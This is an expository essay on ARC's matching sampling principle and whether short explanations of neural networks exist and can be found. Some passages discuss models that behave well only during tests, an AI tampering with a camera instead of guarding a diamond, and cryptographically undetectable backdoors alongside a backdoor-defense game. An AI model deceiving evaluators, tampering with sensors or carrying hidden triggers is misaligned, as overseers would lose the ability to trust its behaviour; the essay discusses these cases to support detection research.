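ARC hopes to do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose that a detector reports a catastrophe only if three separate tests are all positive, and that each is positive for one input in a million. If we know from the structure that the tests are independent, we can multiply their probabilities and get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each probability separately takes about 3 million samples in total, while waiting for all three tests to be positive at once would take about 10¹⁸. This estimate still samples each test, so it is only partly mechanistic.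 The MSP doesn't guarantee such gains, but ARC expects that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano makes a bolder conjecture, that for every problem mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than the best empirical method does.

The division between structure and accident is less clear when someone has chosen θ for its accidents. Suppose θ is 1,000 bits long, and each of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings gives an unrelated random function from 20-bit inputs to 0 or 1. Someone picks the setting whose average output is furthest from one half. With so many settings to choose from, that average differs from one half by about 1.8 percentage points, some 37 times the typical difference for one such function.

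The only explanation for this gap is the way someone chose the function. Sampling starts to do better than a guess of one half after about 760 runs, but an estimator that isn't given the gap would need to go through most of the million inputs to find it.

ARC would let π state that the function is unusually biased, and have G accept this without checking. It concedes that this conflicts slightly with its claim that π describes only structure. The alternative is to allow G an extra factor of |θ| in running time so that it can check. Here that would mean 760,000 runs, enough to cover most of the inputs. For a network with a trillion parameters, the same factor would make the method far too slow, and ARC doesn't expect it to be feasible in practice.

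### Is the limit on length an argument or a restatement?

The limit of O(|θ|) is partly practical, since ARC wants to learn π alongside the network. ARC also claims "some amount of philosophical justification" for it, arguing that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more non-redundant structure than its own size.

Suppose a circuit takes 1,000 bits to describe and outputs 1 on each of the first 2,000 inputs. A random function would do this with probability 1 in 2²⁰⁰⁰, and there are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ circuits of this size, so we wouldn't expect even one of them to do it by chance. By the no-coincidence principle, there is a reason, such as a final gate that always outputs 1. Once π includes this reason, we can leave out the 2,000 facts it explains. We can repeat this as long as the remaining facts carry more than 1,000 bits of surprise, so no more than about 1,000 bits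 should be left in the end.

This is a real argument from the no-coincidence principle, but it limits surprise, not the length of the explanation. The reason that replaces the 2,000 facts could be longer than the facts themselves. Gowers's principle sets no limit on the length of a reason, and ARC's conjecture about circuits sets only a polynomial one. To get a tighter limit, we would have to assume that every reason is about as short as the thing it explains, which is mostly the belief the argument is meant to support.

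Whether a fact about a network is redundant depends on how much time the estimator has. Every such fact follows from θ, so with unlimited time all structure is redundant and π can be empty. Under a time limit, a fact is non-redundant if the estimator can't derive it quickly enough, and we can't determine how many such facts there are by counting the possible settings of θ.

For example, a layer that connects 1,000 neurons to another 1,000 has a million weights. The neurons in a layer have about 500,000 pairwise covariances, which would fit in an explanation of that size, but about 166 million three-way correlations, which wouldn't. Given the distribution of the inputs, the weights determine all of these correlations, so the correlations can't contain 166 million independent pieces of information, but there may be no fast way to compute them from the weights. If nearly all of them are negligible,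 the presumption of independence lets the explanation treat those as zero, and ARC suggests that π could list the few that matter. The bound is in doubt only if a great many matter and no quick rule produces them.

The bound holds for Hilton's triangle problem and, if we count surprise instead of length, for ARC's ten-parameter network. Both are far simpler than a language model, and the correlations inside a large trained network may not be as easy to summarise.

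### One explanation for a trillion parameters

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and has since described the hope in a form close to the MSP. He imagines a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, m is the amount of computation allowed, and π is an explanation of the network. If X comes from a random network, π can be empty. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, π is the single explanation, about as large as the network, that ARC now hopes for.

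When ARC wanted an explanation for each chosen behaviour, it needed a way to decide which facts to include, and Matolcsi objected that nobody knew how to do this. In Christiano's version, π has to contain all the structure the network has learned. He adds in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that the network's behaviour also contains an exponential amount of unstructured detail, which the estimator should capture more finely as it gets more computation. Nobody has to choose which details to leave out of π, but this version makes the stronger claim that all the learned structure fits in π.

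The MSP shows why a question that takes n bits to pick out may need another n bits of advice. A particular n-bit context has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, so G can be badly wrong about it with little effect on the average. To get a guarantee for that context, we can write it into the parameters and apply the principle to the resulting network of |θ| + n bits. The explanation then has length O(|θ| + n). Christiano's version is a little stronger, because he expects to keep the original π and add n bits, whereas the MSP allows a completely new explanation.

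The extra advice allows the cheating that contexts were supposed to prevent. An answer to three decimal places takes about 10 bits, so for any question longer than that, the n extra bits could just contain the answer. Because the claim about specific questions is easy to satisfy this way, the meaningful test is whether one fixed π works for questions drawn at random.

In Christiano's chess example, a successful estimator would use explanations of two chess programs to predict how often one beats the other from a given position, with less computation than playing out the games. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of this kind exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

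### Programs, and a route through compression

The most general case of the MSP applies to programs instead of networks. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program, and a universal Turing machine can run any other. ARC takes a universal machine as the architecture M and the text of a program as θ. It stops the program after a million steps to limit its running time. The principle then requires a single estimator that works for every program, given advice no longer than a fixed multiple of the program's length.

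Solving this case would solve the others, provided the limit on steps is high enough. We can rewrite any network as a program that contains θ and a fixed description of the architecture. That description doesn't grow with θ, so the O(|θ|) bound still holds.

ARC also considers a version with no advice, in which the context c is a random program. A given n-bit program then has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, so G can be wrong about it until ε² is roughly that small. By then G has time for about 2ⁿ runs, roughly enough to try every n-bit explanation. ARC likewise expects that such an estimator would have to search systematically for structure. As ε shrinks, it would have to find the right answer for every program, which ARC calls an arguably bold claim.

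Compression might offer a way to prove the MSP. ARC calls a program θ efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild θ in time O(|θ|) and then run it. The first step would be to find an estimator that needs no advice and works for every θ that isn't efficiently compressible. For any other θ, the advice π would be an efficient compression of θ that can't itself be efficiently compressed. G would check that π rebuilds θ, then apply the first estimator to π.

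The circuit that always outputs TRUE shows why this might work. Once we know that its bottom half is the negation of its top half, 22 bits determine the whole circuit instead of 45. The compression saves exactly the 23 bits of surprise that the explanation carried. (In such a small circuit, stating the rule would use up more than the saving, but for a large one the rule would hardly count.)

If the route works, π is never longer than θ, because π is a compressed version of θ. That would establish the strictest reading of "no larger than the network", whereas a big-O bound would still allow π to be a constant multiple of θ's length.

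ARC points out that any strange property of a network allows some compression. Suppose that θ has 1,000 bits and only one setting in 2¹⁰⁰ has the property. We can list all the settings that have it and give the position of θ in the list, which takes 900 bits plus a description of the property. But to recover θ we would have to test up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, so a short description may be far too slow to use. If some θ misleads the first estimator and has only slow compressions, the route doesn't cover it. ARC hopes there are no such cases, reasoning that structure which misleads an estimator should also allow a faster compression of θ.

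Compression also isn't quite the same as structure, because a random string can't be compressed, yet calling it random describes everything important about it. ARC therefore also considers sophistication, roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set of which the string is a typical member. π could describe such a set, and G could treat θ as a random draw from it. The question would then be about a typical member of that set instead of one unusual network, and an estimator might need no further advice to answer it. ARC calls this its current best guess about how to communicate structure.

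Both ideas depend on having good estimators for random instances. Random multilayer networks may not be general enough, because they can't run arbitrary programs. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, can run them. ARC thinks estimating the average output of random recurrent networks would be a major step towards the full principle.

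## Behaviours that may need a longer explanation, or have none

Recurrent networks are hard to analyse because they apply a short list of parameters repeatedly, which can produce results far more complicated than the list. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970, is a very simple system of this type. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Christiano used it in 2022 as a counterexample to the idea that explanations are always smaller than the things they explain.

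### Simple rules with complicated consequences

Suppose we fill a large grid at random, with a tenth of the cells alive, and put sensors on two cells, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of steps. If their firings were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001 per cent of steps, but suppose it does so a hundred times as often. This happens because of gliders, groups of five live cells that reappear one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. A glider that passes A reaches B 100 steps later.

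A glider fits in a block of nine cells, so this explanation is short. But as Christiano pointed out in his post for ARC, another correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Specifying that pattern can take 250 bits, which is more than the perhaps 200 bits needed to write down the rules of the game. The pattern could also be much larger.

*Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes a design that enthusiasts completed in November 2022, which can build any constructible pattern from 15 gliders on an otherwise empty grid. Since the number of gliders never changes, their starting positions must contain all the information about the finished pattern. For a pattern that takes a million bits to describe, each of the gliders' 30 coordinates would need about 33,000 bits, which puts the gliders some 2^33,000 cells apart. No random grid we could simulate would contain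 that arrangement.

Christiano's reply to his own counterexample relies on this rarity. Gliders can cause a large correlation only because the grid is big enough for them to form often by chance. If a search over random cells uses as much computation as the simulation, it should find gliders about as soon as they form in the simulation. The description of a pattern may then be longer than the rules, but finding the pattern takes no more computation than running the system.

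The reply is convincing for averages. Suppose a pattern appears in a fraction p of runs and changes the output from 0 to 1 whenever it does. An estimator that ignores the pattern is off by p. Averaging m random runs gives a typical error of about √(p/m), which is smaller than p only when m is more than 1/p. By then the pattern should have appeared about once. An estimator given the same amount of time as sampling therefore loses little accuracy by ignoring the pattern until there has been time for about 1/p runs.

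However, the estimator also has to recognise the pattern, which could take much longer. Suppose a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells runs for 1,000 steps, or a billion cell updates. Every cell has a block of cells around it at every step, so a billion blocks might contain the pattern. We could test a block by copying it into an empty region of 50 by 50 cells and running it for 100 steps, which takes 250,000 updates. In the time one run takes, we could test only 4,000 blocks. This would be enough to find a pattern that makes up one block in 4,000, but finding one that appears once per run would take as long as about 250,000 runs. A better search would discard most blocks after a quick check, but we would need some idea of what to look for.

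Rare patterns are also a problem when the behaviour itself is rare. If a pattern causes a catastrophe once in a trillion runs, a search that takes as much compute as one run will almost certainly miss it. A directed search can do much better than chance. Eppstein, in *Searching for Spaceships*, describes a program that looks for patterns that travel across the grid as gliders do. It found a new one, which moves two cells every seven steps, in a space of 2¹²⁶ possible states. Checking them all at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10²¹ years. The program instead works out which states can follow from each state it reaches, so it can ignore nearly all the others. But Eppstein could specify exactly what he was looking for. A search for the unknown cause of a catastrophe would need an equally precise target and a method that works inside a neural network.

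Christiano's reply is also harder to combine with a limit on length when a network reuses its parameters. If a network uses each parameter once per run, a search that takes as long as one run cannot produce an explanation much longer than θ. But a recurrent network with 1,000 parameters that runs for a million steps performs about a billion operations, so a search with that many operations could produce an explanation a million times as long as θ. That would satisfy Christiano's 2022 claim, but the MSP limits π to a fixed multiple of |θ|.

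Under the MSP, the estimator would have to find such a pattern itself. It can run for as long as the network does, so it could search again whenever it needs the pattern instead of reading it from π. Whether this works in general is unknown. ARC thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise in random recurrent networks than in random networks that use each weight only once. In 2025, it was still looking for an estimator for the recurrent networks.

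A common pattern always has a short description. At any given place and time, at most a million patterns can each have a probability of one in a million or more, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. We could list these patterns and identify ours by its position in the list. The description would then need about 20 bits for the position, plus the rules and a short program for making the list. But running the program could take an enormous amount of computation, so the Game of Life is a counterexample only if the explanation has to be quick to use as well as short.

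### AlphaZero

AlphaZero shows the same trade-off between length and running time in a real neural network. The program and random seed that determine its parameters are far shorter than θ, but an estimator that used them would have to repeat all of training. The researcher at ARC who gave this example hoped to avoid that with a series of programs that are longer but run faster, and such a series could fit within the MSP's limit. If each program were twice as long as the one before, and the last were as long as θ, the whole series would be less than twice as long as θ, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2.

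Nobody has written the programs of intermediate length. A saved copy of the half-trained network wouldn't qualify, because it has as many parameters as the finished one. A program half as long as θ would have to contain some of what AlphaZero learned in training, perhaps a compact way of judging pawn positions, in a form that let a computer quickly rebuild the rest. We don't know whether what AlphaZero learned can be divided in this way.

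The researcher who proposed the series connects it with sophistication, the idea of describing a set in which θ is a typical member. Here, the shortest program describes the set of networks that this training method produces from different seeds. An estimator could then predict how a typical member of the set plays and ignore quirks that come from a single seed, but it would still need a way to do this without training a few members. AlphaZero therefore doesn't challenge the limit on length, but it is unclear whether any short description of it is also fast enough.

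### Truths with no reason

The objections so far assume that there is something to explain. In *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, Conway (2013) argues that some simple truths of arithmetic may have no reason behind them. His example is a sequence of whole numbers in which an even number n is followed by 3n/2, and an odd number n by 3n/4 rounded to the nearest whole number. Starting from 8, the sequence continues 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. Conway followed it past 10⁴⁰⁰, and after 200,000 steps it had passed 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. He believed that it never returns to 8 and that nobody will ever prove this.

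There is a good heuristic argument that the sequence never returns to 8. If a large number n in the sequence is equally likely to be even or odd, the sequence grows by about 6 per cent per step on average. Each step also multiplies 1/n by either 2/3 or 4/3, so 1/n stays the same on average, and the chance of n ever falling by a factor of F is at most 1 in F. For a sequence that has reached 10⁴⁰⁰, the chance of getting back to 8 is less than 1 in 10³⁹⁹.

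Conway called such claims "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious". He thought we shouldn't expect a proof when there is no reason for the claim to be true. The sequence could in principle return to 8 by chance, and a proof would need some fact about these numbers that rules that out.

He did record one result that made him less sure of the probabilities. The sequence starting from 82 falls by a factor of nearly 76,000 over 227 steps, when it should have grown by a factor of about 500,000. By the argument above, the chance of such a fall from any given step is at most 1 in 76,000. But Conway's graph covers 20,000 forward steps for each of six sequences, and one such fall among 120,000 steps isn't much of a reason to give up the assumption.

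This example is less of a problem for ARC than it first appears, because the presumption of independence predicts that the sequence never returns to 8, and as far as anyone can tell it doesn't. π can be empty because there is no structure for it to describe. A return to 8 after the sequence had passed 10⁴⁰⁰ would be the outrageous coincidence that needed explaining. Some other sequences do return to their starting number, and for those we can find at least part of a reason. The sequence from 44 returns after 12 steps, which is possible because 3¹² is within 1.4 per cent of 2¹⁹, so the multiplications nearly cancel and rounding makes up the difference.

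A truth can also have a reason but no proof. Conway describes a similar game with 24 simple rules and shows that, for any consistent axioms we choose, there is a starting number from which the game never stops, but the axioms can't prove this. The game from that number searches for a contradiction in the axioms. It never stops because there isn't one, and Gödel showed that such axioms can't prove their own consistency.

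Matolcsi mentions a more troubling case for ARC, the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size that is a multiple of four. Here the presumption of independence predicts the opposite. In a 20 by 20 grid, any two random rows have a probability of about 0.176 of agreeing in exactly half their places. There are 190 pairs of rows and 2⁴⁰⁰ grids, so we should expect about

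2⁴⁰⁰ × 0.176¹⁹⁰ ≈ 10⁻²³

According to the Hadamard conjecture, a Hadamard matrix exists for every size that is a multiple of four. For many sizes, we know why one exists. For example, putting four copies of a Hadamard matrix together, with the signs reversed in one of them, gives another of twice the size. But no known construction works for every multiple of four, and Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't find even a simple heuristic argument for the conjecture. Matolcsi concluded that ARC is more or less committed to believing either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. He also wasn't convinced that every proved theorem has an explanation as simple as its statement. One of his examples was Euler's formula for the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ….

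The objection is that an explanation may have to be much longer than the statement it explains. A Hadamard matrix of size n proves that one of that size exists, but writing it out takes n² bits, while the statement only has to name n. A trained network is a more favourable case for ARC, because a statement about it already includes all of its parameters θ, so the explanation is allowed to be much longer. Still, the belief that surprising facts have short reasons came from mathematics, so an exception there would weaken the case for it in networks.

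Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician and computer scientist, makes the stronger claim that some mathematical facts are true for no reason. His example is the number Ω, the probability that a program eventually halts if we choose its bits by tossing a coin. *The Halting Probability Omega* defines it as a sum in which each K-bit program that halts contributes 1/2^K.

The first N bits of Ω are enough to work out which programs of up to N bits halt. Suppose Ω starts 0.101 in binary, so it lies between 0.625 and 0.75. We run all programs side by side and keep a running total, adding 1/2^K whenever a program of K bits halts. The total eventually reaches 0.625. After that, no other program of three bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 0.125 and bring the total to at least 0.75, which is more than Ω.

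No general method can tell whether programs halt, so bits this informative must be very hard to obtain. Chaitin showed that we can't calculate them with a program much shorter than they are, or prove them from simpler axioms. *The Limits of Mathematics* concludes that they are true "by accident". The argument depends on the premise, in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, that an explanation has to be simpler than what it explains.

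Not everyone accepts this way of putting it. In a mailing-list discussion titled *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, a critic objected that Chaitin had confused being unprovable with being unprovable from a particular set of axioms, since every bit of Ω is provable in some system. Another contributor, citing a book by the logician Torkel Franzén, thought it unclear what "true for a reason" means. One could say that a bit of Ω is 1 for a reason, namely that certain programs halt and others don't.

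The dispute matters less for ARC than Chaitin's premise, which is stricter than ARC's. ARC allows an explanation to be as long as the thing it explains, so if a network stored N bits of Ω in its parameters, π could list them, as it would list memorised birthdays. The bits also show no bias that would need explaining. According to *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, every block of k bits provably appears in Ω with a frequency of exactly 1/2^k in the long run, as we would expect from coin tosses.

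Another difference from Ω is that we can always calculate a network's behaviour, given enough time. The nearest equivalent is a function that treats its input as a program, runs it for up to a million steps and outputs 1 if it halts. The later digits of the function's average output may well have no explanation shorter than running all the programs. But π could include about |θ| of the average's binary digits, and sampling would need roughly 4^|θ| runs to estimate the average more accurately. Facts like this therefore don't make π too long, but a bare list of digits hardly counts as an explanation.

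### Networks chosen for their bad luck

ARC faces this difficulty when someone has chosen θ for properties it has by chance, as with the unusually biased function chosen from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random ones. A training algorithm can cause the same problem by trying a million random settings of θ and keeping the one with the highest average output. If each setting again gives an unrelated random function of 20-bit inputs, the highest average will typically be about 50.24 per cent.

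An explanation built up alongside training can still account for the bias. The explaining algorithm has access to the search, so it can record in π, in a few dozen bits, that θ had the highest average of a million candidates. The estimator can then calculate how far the highest of a million should be from 50 per cent, and the result will typically be right to within about 0.01 points. But ARC acknowledges that there is no short proof that θ really is an unlucky choice, so the estimator has to assume that π is correct.

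Checking would take the extra factor of |θ| in running time that ARC considers infeasible. Picking the most extreme of 2^b candidates produces a gap about √(1.4b) times the typical size, so sampling can begin to detect it after about N/(1.4b) runs, where N is the number of inputs. A mechanistic estimator has to go through most of the inputs, which takes about 1.4b times as long, and b can be as large as |θ|.

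ARC prefers not to require that π be checked. If someone shows that an explaining algorithm is accurate on average over the random choices in training, that guarantee already covers the algorithm's claims about bad luck. For the version of the MSP in which π only has to exist, ARC argues by analogy that if π may include the claim that a brute-force search picked θ, it may also include the claim that an all-knowing oracle did.

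The argument is more convincing for the explaining algorithm than for the oracle, because the algorithm has a record of how θ came about. Without such a record, a developer who receives π can't tell a true report of bad luck from a false one, and somebody could use the same report to hide a mechanism. The contexts in the MSP give some protection, since a real mechanism would usually affect the averages in many contexts, and a single remark about luck wouldn't predict all those averages.

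### Facts learned from data

Much of the reason for a language model's behaviour lies outside the computer. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, predicts "Obama" after the word "Barack". A full explanation would include the 2008 election and the events that led to it, none of which is in the network. Matolcsi argued in 2025 that ARC must therefore accept some facts as given, which he called empirical regularities. He said this was his biggest fear about the search for explanations, because it is unclear where to stop. If ARC accepts too much, someone could say that the model behaving well when asked to is just a fact about the data. The explanation would then be no help against a model that behaves well only during tests.

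If ARC accepts too little, the search may never end. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But to find it, the search would have to repeat Newton's work, which the network never did. ARC planned to give the search a budget of some percentage of the computation used in training. The search could use up that budget on discoveries like this before it reached the facts that would reveal deception. Matolcsi called this the problem of capacity allocation, and he expected it to arise for facts about the network's own workings too, just as people have habits they can't account for.

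One reader answered that training already solves a similar problem. A language model memorises the name "Obama" but derives the fall of apples from something more general, without being told to do either. Gradient descent finds this balance by reducing prediction error, and a search for explanations might do the same with the right measure of quality. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because training uses a network's capacity for whatever improves its predictions, and a plan to deceive might not improve them at all. The search would have to explain that plan reliably while ignoring everything else that makes no difference to performance.

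While Matolcsi was at ARC, the researchers also considered working backwards from a detector for catastrophic actions. The detector might be a weaker model that they trust, given enough time to think that it can judge a stronger model's actions. They would treat the two models as a single network and try to explain why it so rarely reports a catastrophe. This might focus the effort on the parts of the stronger model that matter, but Matolcsi reports that nobody had a plan for tracing the detector's output back to those parts.

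Models that use tools or deal with people raise a further problem. If a model solves problems by running code, its success depends on the software that runs the code. ARC answered that an explanation needs to include only as much as the network knows. Matolcsi never understood how this fits with the aim of explaining why the network actually succeeds, rather than why it expects to. He also pointed out that we often explain things by somebody's goals. We expect food on shop shelves because competent people have the job of putting it there, even if we know nothing about the suppliers. Without appealing to goals, explanations would become impossibly long. But "the AI is competent and its job is to guard the diamond" would explain a camera picture of a safe diamond equally well whether the AI had guarded the diamond or tampered with the camera.

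Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. A year earlier, its researchers had expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This alarmed him for much the same reason as it did Matolcsi: if the value of a queen can lack an explanation, so can the model's honesty. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. An estimator should be able to work out how much less likely a model is to beat a given opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out games. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so every fact about its play should have an explanation of this kind.

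ARC would still accept facts about data from an unknown source, but it would look for the simplest facts from which it can derive the network's performance. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of θ. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model, because it has to specify the model. Christiano expects to end up with a giant collection of simple facts that corresponds very roughly to a subset of the parameters. If he is right, facts from data don't make π larger than the network.

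Christiano would treat tools in the same way. A calculator's accuracy is a fact about the environment, which ARC would learn by prediction, much as the network did. He accepts that this doesn't settle every case. If a model builds another AI to do its job, neither we nor the model can be sure that the new AI is trustworthy, and ARC doesn't promise that its plan would change this.

This approach lets ARC learn about the data from samples, even though it forbids sampling the network. ARC's justification is that training has optimised the network's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, but nothing has optimised the world in that way. In ARC's simplest example, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the mean is 0, and we want the probability that an input exceeds 4, which is about 3 in 100,000. If we counted how many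 of 100 sample inputs exceed 4, we would almost always get 0. If we instead used those inputs to estimate the mean and calculated the probability from it, we would typically be off by about 40 per cent. That is much better, but it assumes a bell curve. If the real data contained more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, 100 inputs would probably not reveal it.

Nobody has yet tested Christiano's reply on a trained network. It also only partly resolves the example of the apples and the Moon, because a preference for simple facts would seem to favour one law of gravity over two separate observations. Christiano answers that ARC should model roughly the same facts as the network does. He expects that learning whatever is needed to predict the network's errors would capture at least everything the network could have learned about the world. But the search could also learn much more than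 the network did, and need much more computation to do it. Data and computation are also harder to separate when a network trains on text it wrote, because a fact about the data is then partly a fact about the network.

Christiano acknowledges that deciding which facts about the data to model is still a question of capacity allocation, and that ARC has paid this area less attention than the rest. He feels fairly good about it, and thinks that if ARC fails, it will probably fail on purely computational systems too. In *Returning to ARC*, he lists separating facts about the environment from computation among ARC's most ambitious goals. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving these goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

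None of these objections identifies a network whose shortest explanation is much longer than θ. The Game of Life and the Hadamard conjecture challenge the limit on length most directly, but a slow calculation can replace a long description in the Game of Life, and the Hadamard conjecture isn't about networks. AlphaZero raises a problem with the time needed to use an explanation, as does a network chosen for bad luck if the estimator has to check claims about luck. Ω, unverified claims about luck, and facts from data are more of a challenge to the idea of explanation itself, because π could be short and lead to accurate estimates while assuming what ARC wants to find out.

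## Short explanations that may be impossible to find

There are 2^k different texts of k bits. A computer testing a billion texts a second would try every 40-bit text in 18 minutes, but an explanation as large as GPT-3 would have 2.8 trillion bits. Even if ARC proved that such an explanation exists, nobody could find it by trying texts one at a time.

Training faces the same problem and gets around it. Christiano hopes that whatever makes it possible to find the network also makes it possible to find the explanation.

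### Searching for the network and its explanation together

In ARC's 2022 post on explaining model behaviours, Christiano considers three ways of training a network. The simplest is to try every setting of its parameters θ until one works, which takes up to 2^|θ| tries. If some good explanation has no more bits than θ, an exhaustive search will find it within the same number of tries. So explaining takes no longer than training, if we can test an explanation about as quickly as a network.

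This argument works only if the explanation is literally no longer than θ. Under the looser O(|θ|) bound, an explanation might be twice as long as θ, and searching through all 2^(2|θ|) texts of that length takes the square of the training time. A 40-bit network has about a trillion possible settings of θ, but there are about a trillion trillion 80-bit texts.

The argument also assumes that good networks are as rare as good explanations. If one parameter setting in a million works, training ends after about a million tries, however long θ is. If only one explanation π of |θ| bits is good, finding it could still take 2^|θ| tries. This assumption is close to the hope behind surprise accounting, that the surprise in an explanation need not exceed the optimisation in the network.

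Christiano's second case is local search, which starts from a network, tries small random changes and keeps the ones that reduce the loss (the measure of error that training is meant to lower). Suppose that one change in a billion helps. Each step then amounts to about 30 bits of optimisation, and a thousand steps to 30,000 bits. A single search for 30,000 bits would be hopeless, but a thousand searches for 30 bits each take only about a trillion tries in total.

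We could build an explanation the same way, as long as the change that turns a good enough explanation at step N into a good one at step N + 1 is never larger than the change to the network. If a single step needed 60 bits instead of 30, that step would take a million times as long as all the rest of training.

A network might contain a mechanism that has no effect on its output until a change to one parameter connects it. After this small change, an explanation that had left the mechanism out would have to describe all of it at once. ARC's newer plan, in which π covers everything the network has learned, would help if the explanation already included the mechanism before the change.

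Real networks are trained by gradient descent, which calculates for every parameter at once which direction would lower the loss, instead of trying changes at random. Each step takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. For GPT-3, a single calculation gives the directions for all 175 billion parameters, so the number of possible changes no longer measures how hard the right one was to find. To match this, the search for explanations would also need a gradient, meaning a score that improves steadily as π gets closer to being right. In ARC's circuit that always outputs TRUE, total surprise wasn't such a score, because noticing the pattern of NOTs hardly lowered it until someone also noticed the pattern of gates. Christiano wrote only that gradient descent is more complicated to analyse, and that if ARC can handle local search, it can very plausibly handle gradient descent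 too. Gradient descent is the largest gap in the argument, because it is the only one of the three methods that anybody uses to train large models.

*Returning to ARC* calls the claim that explaining isn't much harder than finding a "much riskier bet" than the claim that good explanations exist. Its main reason for optimism is the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand, so perhaps gradient descent can explain what gradient descent finds. But ARC needs more than eventual success. If explaining a phenomenon took a thousand times as much work as finding it, mathematicians might still explain it over a few generations, but no developer could pay a thousand times the cost of training. Christiano seems to accept this standard, since he writes in the post's comments that ARC is prepared to give up on any method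 that scales worse than training.

One reader thought this sounded like a bet on P = NP, and was told that the bet might well fail but isn't really related to that question. If P equalled NP, we could quickly find a short solution to any problem whose solutions we can quickly check. ARC needs to do this only for trained networks, and it can use information about how they were trained.

### Explaining while training

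In 2025, ARC turned the hope into a conjecture, the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into the parameters θ. The seed stands for all the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters and the examples used at each step. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces the explanation π. Because E can replay training from the seed, it has access to every step that led to θ.

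According to the conjecture, every T has a matching E that runs in time O(Time(T)) and whose output lets a mechanistic estimator match sampling. The condition on the estimator's error is the same as in the main version, with θ = T(s) and π = E(s), except that the average is over seeds as well as contexts. E may therefore fail on some training runs if they are rare enough.

If E takes exactly as long as T, training and explaining the network together take twice as long as training alone. ARC calls this an "alignment tax" of 100 per cent, and considers it a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The O() would allow any fixed multiple, so the conjecture alone doesn't limit the tax to 100 per cent. ARC expects the same pattern for other resources. For example, if training is limited to a certain amount of memory, an explaining algorithm with the same limit should be able to find an adequate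 π.

Train-and-explain doesn't directly limit the length of π. Training runs the network many times, so an explaining algorithm with as much time could write a π far longer than θ. But at the lowest precision, ε = 1, the estimator has only about as much time as one run of the network. If the network uses each parameter once per run, the estimator can read only O(|θ|) of π in that time. At higher precision it could read more. So this version directly limits the time spent finding π but only indirectly limits its length, which is the reverse of the main version.

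### Reading the finished weights

Cryptography gives a strong reason to think that the simpler approach of waiting until training is over and then studying θ can't work for every network. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting any program so that nobody can learn anything useful from its code beyond its input-output behaviour. The formal definition is slightly weaker: if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs and one of them is obfuscated, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which of the two it was. So if one program had a clear structure and the other didn't, nobody could feasibly detect that structure in the rewritten code.

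A neural network is a program too, so someone could in principle obfuscate the algorithm inside it. The obfuscated network might still have a short explanation π, made up of the original program and the random choices used to obfuscate it. An estimator could check π by repeating the obfuscation and comparing the result with θ. Since obfuscation makes programs much larger, π could easily be shorter than θ, yet nobody could feasibly work π out from θ. Obfuscation is therefore a serious threat to the claim that we can find short explanations, even if they always exist.

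Obfuscating a network doesn't interfere with sampling, because the outputs stay the same. But a mechanistic estimator needs π to match sampling on an obfuscated network, and π has to come from someone who knows more about the network than its finished weights.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect by inspecting the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the defender the easier task of deciding whether one particular input triggers a backdoor, rather than judging the whole model in advance.

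They describe this as a game about functions that output 0 or 1. An attacker picks an original function f and a distribution of inputs. One input is then drawn at random from that distribution as the trigger. The attacker has to produce a second function that gives a different output from f on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which function it received. The defender has the function's full description and can also see its outputs on random inputs. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

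With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best defender's probability of error is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to a maximum of 50 per cent, the error rate of guessing. The defender uses the function's outputs on a small random sample to predict what f should give on the suspicious input, and compares this with the actual output. Because the sample is small, it is unlikely to include any of the altered inputs. The defender can make the prediction more reliable by repeating it on fresh samples and taking a majority vote.

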